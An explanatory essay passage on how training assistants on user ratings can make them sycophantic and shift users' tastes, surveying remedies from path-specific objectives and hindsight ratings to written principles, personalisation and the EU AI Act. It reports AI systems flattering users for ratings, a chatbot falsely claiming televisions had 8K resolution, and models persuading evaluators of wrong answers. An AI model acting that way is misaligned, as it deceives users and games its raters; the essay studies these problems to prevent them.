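Companies already train assistants on users' feedback, without waiting for trials like that one. Suppose Ines spends a year showing an assistant drafts of her screenplay. In January she enjoys praise but would rather have honest notes. The assistant mostly agrees with her, and by December she would rather have a reader who agrees with her. She now tends to give a thumbs-up when the assistant agrees, and a company that trains on her ratings will make it agree with her even more.

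Researchers and companies have proposed several ways out of this loop. They differ mainly in whose judgement they use to correct or replace Ines's December ratings.

### Blocking credit for changing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving a system no credit for reward it gained by changing its user. They call a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

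A causal diagram with four points illustrates the idea: the assistant's reply, the screenplay, Ines's taste for agreement and her ratings. One chain of arrows runs from the reply through the screenplay to the ratings, because useful notes improve the script and that pleases her. Another runs from the reply through her taste to the ratings, because flattery makes her fonder of flattery. A system has an incentive to control anything on a chain from its action to its score. If we delete the arrow from the reply to her taste, her taste is no longer on such a chain, and the system has no incentive to control it.

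Replies will still affect her taste in real life. Training can only calculate the score as if they didn't:

score of reply a = U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total of her ratings, ā is a default reply, and Z_ā is the taste she would have had after the default reply.

Suppose the company adds up one rating from spring and one from autumn, using invented numbers. Ines starts out rating honest notes 7 and flattering ones 6, but a spring of flattery would raise her autumn rating for flattery to 9. Flattery then totals 6 + 9 = 15 and honesty totals 7 + 7 = 14, so ordinary training favours flattery. With the arrow deleted and honest notes as the default, the company scores the autumn flattery by the taste she would have had after honest notes. Flattery then totals 6 + 6 = 12, below honesty's 14, so training favours honesty.

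This method only stops the assistant from gaining reward from a change in her taste. Unlike the penalty on preference change in the simulated recommender, it doesn't lower the reward if her taste changes anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Across 100 runs, the method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, since even a system that picked articles at random shifted them somewhat, and an accurate system shifted them faster because it showed users the same topics more often.

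Something similar could happen to Ines. If she rates flattery 7.5 from the start, it earns 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 even with the arrow deleted, which beats honesty's 14. The assistant then flatters her to satisfy her existing taste, which grows stronger as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influence from many directions. A taste for agreement may be less stable, because the agreeable replies that earn good ratings also strengthen the taste.

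The result also depends on the default. In another test, a simulated agent could reach an ice cream before it melted only by pushing a person off the path into a river. An ordinary agent did this and earned 10 points. The path-specific agent took the long way round for 1 point, but it used the short path if the person had already fallen in by accident. That flexibility is sensible in the ice cream test. With Ines, it means that an assistant that has changed her taste by accident will go on to cater to the change if the company resets the default to her current taste before every reply. If the company instead keeps her January taste as the default permanently, the assistant will ignore any good reasons she later has for wanting gentler notes.

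The main practical problem is that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure these scores. Such an experiment would need an Ines who had read the flattering notes but had the taste of someone who hadn't. Developers therefore need a good simulation of her, or strong assumptions. They also have to decide what to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In their own news test, they protected users' interests but allowed the system to build users' loyalty.

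Ashton and Franklin object to this method as they did to the penalty, because it treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. An assistant trained this way would get no credit for making Ines fonder of flattery or for teaching her to appreciate criticism.

### Rating advice after its consequences appear

When Ines rates a set of notes on the day she gets them, she has to guess where they will lead, and the assistant can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. They propose showing raters what happened next before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a model simulates them. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant's claims don't feed into it, so the assistant can't improve its score by exaggerating how well things will turn out.

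Researchers trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three televisions had it. Another model simulated the shoppers and rated the advice. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, and one chatbot falsely claimed that two of the televisions were 8K. Training on ratings given in hindsight raised both satisfaction and real value.

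Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Once buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The value measure is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

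| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when advice has a consequence that anyone can check. Here, participants could check whether the television had 8K resolution, and the researchers told them what to look for.

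Ines's case is only partly like this. If she likes flattering notes because she believes them, learning that eight agents turned the script down could change her rating. But the method's mathematics assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed while their beliefs about the outcome vary. By December she may know about the rejections and still want the reader who loved her script. The method's effect on sycophancy was also small. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

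Simulation has one advantage over waiting a year. Real hindsight comes from Ines in December, after her taste has changed, so relying on it has the same weakness as the objective that scored everything by Bob's final preferences. A simulation could show Ines in January how the year might go, including how she might change, and ask her to rate it. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, since they simulated the outcome of only one purchase. They acknowledge that long chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

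### Raters who were not in the conversation

The company could have a professional script reader who has never used the assistant do the rating instead of Ines. The reader hasn't spent a year getting used to agreement and wouldn't be flattered by praise for someone else's screenplay. Standard RLHF with paid annotators already works roughly like this.

The assistant can still mislead outside raters. Liang and colleagues point out that a separate evaluator's beliefs also depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant can gain by sounding right. The earlier finding that RLHF taught models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers is an example. An experienced script reader would be hard to fool about a screenplay, but nobody can supply an expert for every question users ask.

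Outside raters also don't know what Ines wants. She might have asked for gentle notes because she is recovering from an illness, or she might be writing the script only to amuse her nieces. The more the company tells raters about her, the less privacy she has. Raters who have never used an assistant will become harder to find, and people who avoid assistants on purpose may have unusual tastes. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing an assistant trained on its own users' ratings with one trained on the ratings of people it has never influenced.

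A variation keeps Ines as the rater but has her rate something other than what she receives. Farquhar and colleagues discuss decoupled approval, a 2020 proposal by Uesato and others in which the reward is for a different action from the one the system took. The assistant might send Ines one set of notes and ask her to rate another set it could have sent. If the notes she received put her in a good mood, that would not raise their own score. This deals with the influence of a single reply, but not with a taste she has built up over a year and brings to every rating.

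### Asking people what they want to see

Platforms could ask people what they want to see instead of inferring it from what they react to. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

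Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preferences conflicted for political tweets.

The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by their answers (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's selection. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because users didn't mind it. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell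 considerably without users seeing more from their own side.

The re-ranking is a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Real platforms also seldom get such answers, since few users fill in surveys. People would probably spend less time on a platform that ranked posts by these answers.

Asking people what they want corrects for impulsive feedback. Ines might give flattering notes a quick thumbs-up but say, when asked, that she wants fewer of them. This would work in January, but by December she wants agreement even on reflection, and asking more carefully won't recover her earlier preference.

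### Letting people set the terms in advance

The company could also ask Ines how she wants to change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system tell people what it has inferred about them, with examples from their own history. Someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether this was a real taste or an anomaly. In March, the assistant might tell Ines that she has been giving higher ratings to notes that agree with her, show her three of them, and ask whether it should learn from this. If she called it a guilty pleasure, which Ashton and Franklin use to mean something a person likes but wishes they didn't, the company would leave those ratings out of training.

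No experiment has shown how well this works. Asking users in December may be too late, and asking them in January commits them to a view they may later reject. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Like the Russian nobleman's wife, the assistant has to choose between the earlier instruction and the later one.

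A company can reduce the conflict without resolving it. Ines might choose a rule under which the assistant stays blunt for a week after she asks it to stop, then does as she says. The delay would protect her from a request made on a bad evening but not from a gradual change in her preferences, because a taste that took a year to form will still be there a week later.

### Written principles

A company can also write down how its assistant should behave and train it to meet that standard, which stays the same when Ines's taste changes. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec, which includes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Under the spec, models should also avoid sycophancy. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can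 override, and OpenAI writes that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An earlier OpenAI summary adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record how these principles have expanded. The section on other objectives dates from September 2025. In October 2025, the company added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section has the highest level of authority, so users and developers can't switch it off. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should respond when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise.

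Under these principles, the assistant shouldn't start calling Ines's script brilliant just because she has been giving praise a thumbs-up. But if she tells it in December to stop criticising, it should do much of what she asks, under the rule about explicit instructions. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit request keeps the change visible. This is a reasonable safeguard against unnoticed changes, but it doesn't help if the assistant has changed what she asks for.

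The ban on non-beneficial time requires someone to decide which time is beneficial. Ines might spend two hours a day on her script with an assistant that she finds delightful. Under this principle, OpenAI has to decide whether that time benefits her, which her own ratings can no longer show.

Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it mostly prefers broad principles to specific rules, because a model that follows rules mechanically may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. For Ines, a rule such as "always name three weaknesses" would be easy to check but sometimes produce silly notes. A principle of caring about her long-term interests would allow for the illness or the nieces, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the model had followed it.

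The evidence that written principles change behaviour comes mainly from AI companies. OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, though it notes that it tested older models against newer policies. It also says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. Training on users' ratings is one way this could happen, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

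### Learning each user's preferences

The methods so far try to protect training from Ines's changed taste, whereas supporters of personalisation want assistants to follow individual tastes much more closely. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average gives everyone direct answers. Those who lose out are often people the annotators don't represent, such as users outside the West. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones.

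Even without personalisation, a shared model influences people's views and may make them more alike. Gârbacea cites research by Abdulhai and others in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, show how little an assistant needs in order to learn a taste. Their method uses requests for revision, such as "make it shorter". It records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, during its first reply and again during its reply after the user has asked for changes. The average difference across a user's conversations gives a direction:

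v = average of (activity after feedback − activity in the first reply)

When the user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of v to the model's activity. It doesn't retrain the model, and the user never has to describe their preferences.

The researchers tested it on 40 simulated users, built from public LinkedIn profiles, with a language model judging which replies each user would prefer. On new topics, the best version raised a small model's Elo score from 1364 to 1605. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about four comparisons in five. A comparison with directions taken from other users indicates that the gain came from matching the direction to the right person. Nobody has yet shown that real people would like the results as much.

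If Ines keeps asking for more encouraging notes, her direction will point towards encouragement. Because the method is meant to work across topics, the assistant may also become more encouraging when she asks about a lump in her neck or the quarrel with her sister. Wang and colleagues assume that people ask for changes, on average, to get replies that satisfy them more. That is plausible, but the direction doesn't show whether she already liked encouragement or came to like it through using the assistant.

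Gârbacea warns that a model that knows someone's values and weak points can choose the arguments most likely to move them, and over time might shift their preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically useful. Gârbacea calls this preference laundering, because the system's aims come to look like the user's wishes. A system could also make people so comfortable with their present values that they never reconsider them. The simulated chatbot that gave the two Mateos opposite advice had learned to do something like this from a short note about each of them.

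Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which the assistant may freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail but needs safeguards when it adapts on sensitive topics or to vulnerable people. Accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone, and users can see, correct and delete what the assistant has learned about them. Gârbacea argues for these limits in a position paper and does not test them.

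The limits work well for someone who likes short answers, but they are harder to apply to Ines because her request for encouragement concerns both tone and accuracy. An assistant can kindly tell her that the second act doesn't work. If she asks it to be kinder still, at some point it will have to leave out that criticism, and someone has to decide where that point is.

### What European law prohibits

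The European Union's AI Act sets a legal limit on manipulation that companies can't adjust in training, but it applies only to serious cases. Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Ashton and Franklin wrote in 2022, while the Act was still a draft, that manipulation by algorithms is ethically dubious and "occasionally illegal".

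A preference change alone is therefore not enough for Article 5 to apply. If the only result of the year is that Ines likes being agreed with, she has made no distorted decision and suffered no significant harm. Suppose instead that the assistant invents an interested producer, and she gives up her job and spends her savings on the film. That is much closer to what the article prohibits, because it combines deception, a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made and a serious loss.

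The wording is open to dispute for cases between these two. The distortion need not be intended, which fits systems that learn their behaviour in training. But "purposefully manipulative" is hard to apply to an assistant that learned to flatter because flattery got good ratings. Article 5 also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't list being lonely or easily swayed.

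The Act requires both a bad process and a bad outcome, the two kinds of harm that El-Sayed and colleagues separate. That is a sensible threshold for a prohibition, because a law against changing people's tastes would cover most advertising and much teaching. But it gives developers little guidance about training, where they have to decide how to score millions of replies that are far from illegal.

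### Whose judgement decides

Every proposal for training protects Ines's feedback by relying either on a judgement other than hers or on her own judgement at a chosen time or under chosen conditions.

| Proposal | Judgement it relies on | How it can fail Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Hers, with the taste she would have had after a default reply | The default is wrong, or her taste changes as a side effect |
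| Hindsight | Hers, once she knows the outcome | She knows the script failed and still wants praise |
| Outside raters | That of people who weren't in the conversation | They don't know what she needs |
| Stated preferences | Hers, when someone asks her | She now sincerely asks for agreement |
| Terms set in advance | Hers, on the day she set them | She had good reasons to change her mind |
| Written principles | The company's | The company misjudges what benefits her |
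| Personalisation | Hers, over the period the system learned from | It treats a taste it gave her as her own |

Better engineering won't remove this choice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of behaving is best by the standards of every version of the person that could result. In January, Ines would want the assistant to be honest all year, but in December she would want it to agree with her all year. No assistant can do both, so any score a company trains on will favour one version of her, or a compromise whose weights somebody has to pick. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because when friends' wishes change, people usually find ways to help them that everyone accepts, without a theory of which wishes count.

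A good friend would probably check whether several of these judgements agree. In Ines's case, her own view in January, an experienced script reader and a written rule against sycophancy all support giving her honest notes, and only her recent ratings support notes that agree with her. A company could treat this pattern as a reason to look more closely before training on the ratings. But it could also appear if harsh notes had made her stop writing, and she had learned over the year that she works better with a gentle reader. Her recent ratings would then be the best guide to what helps her, and the other three judgements would be wrong.
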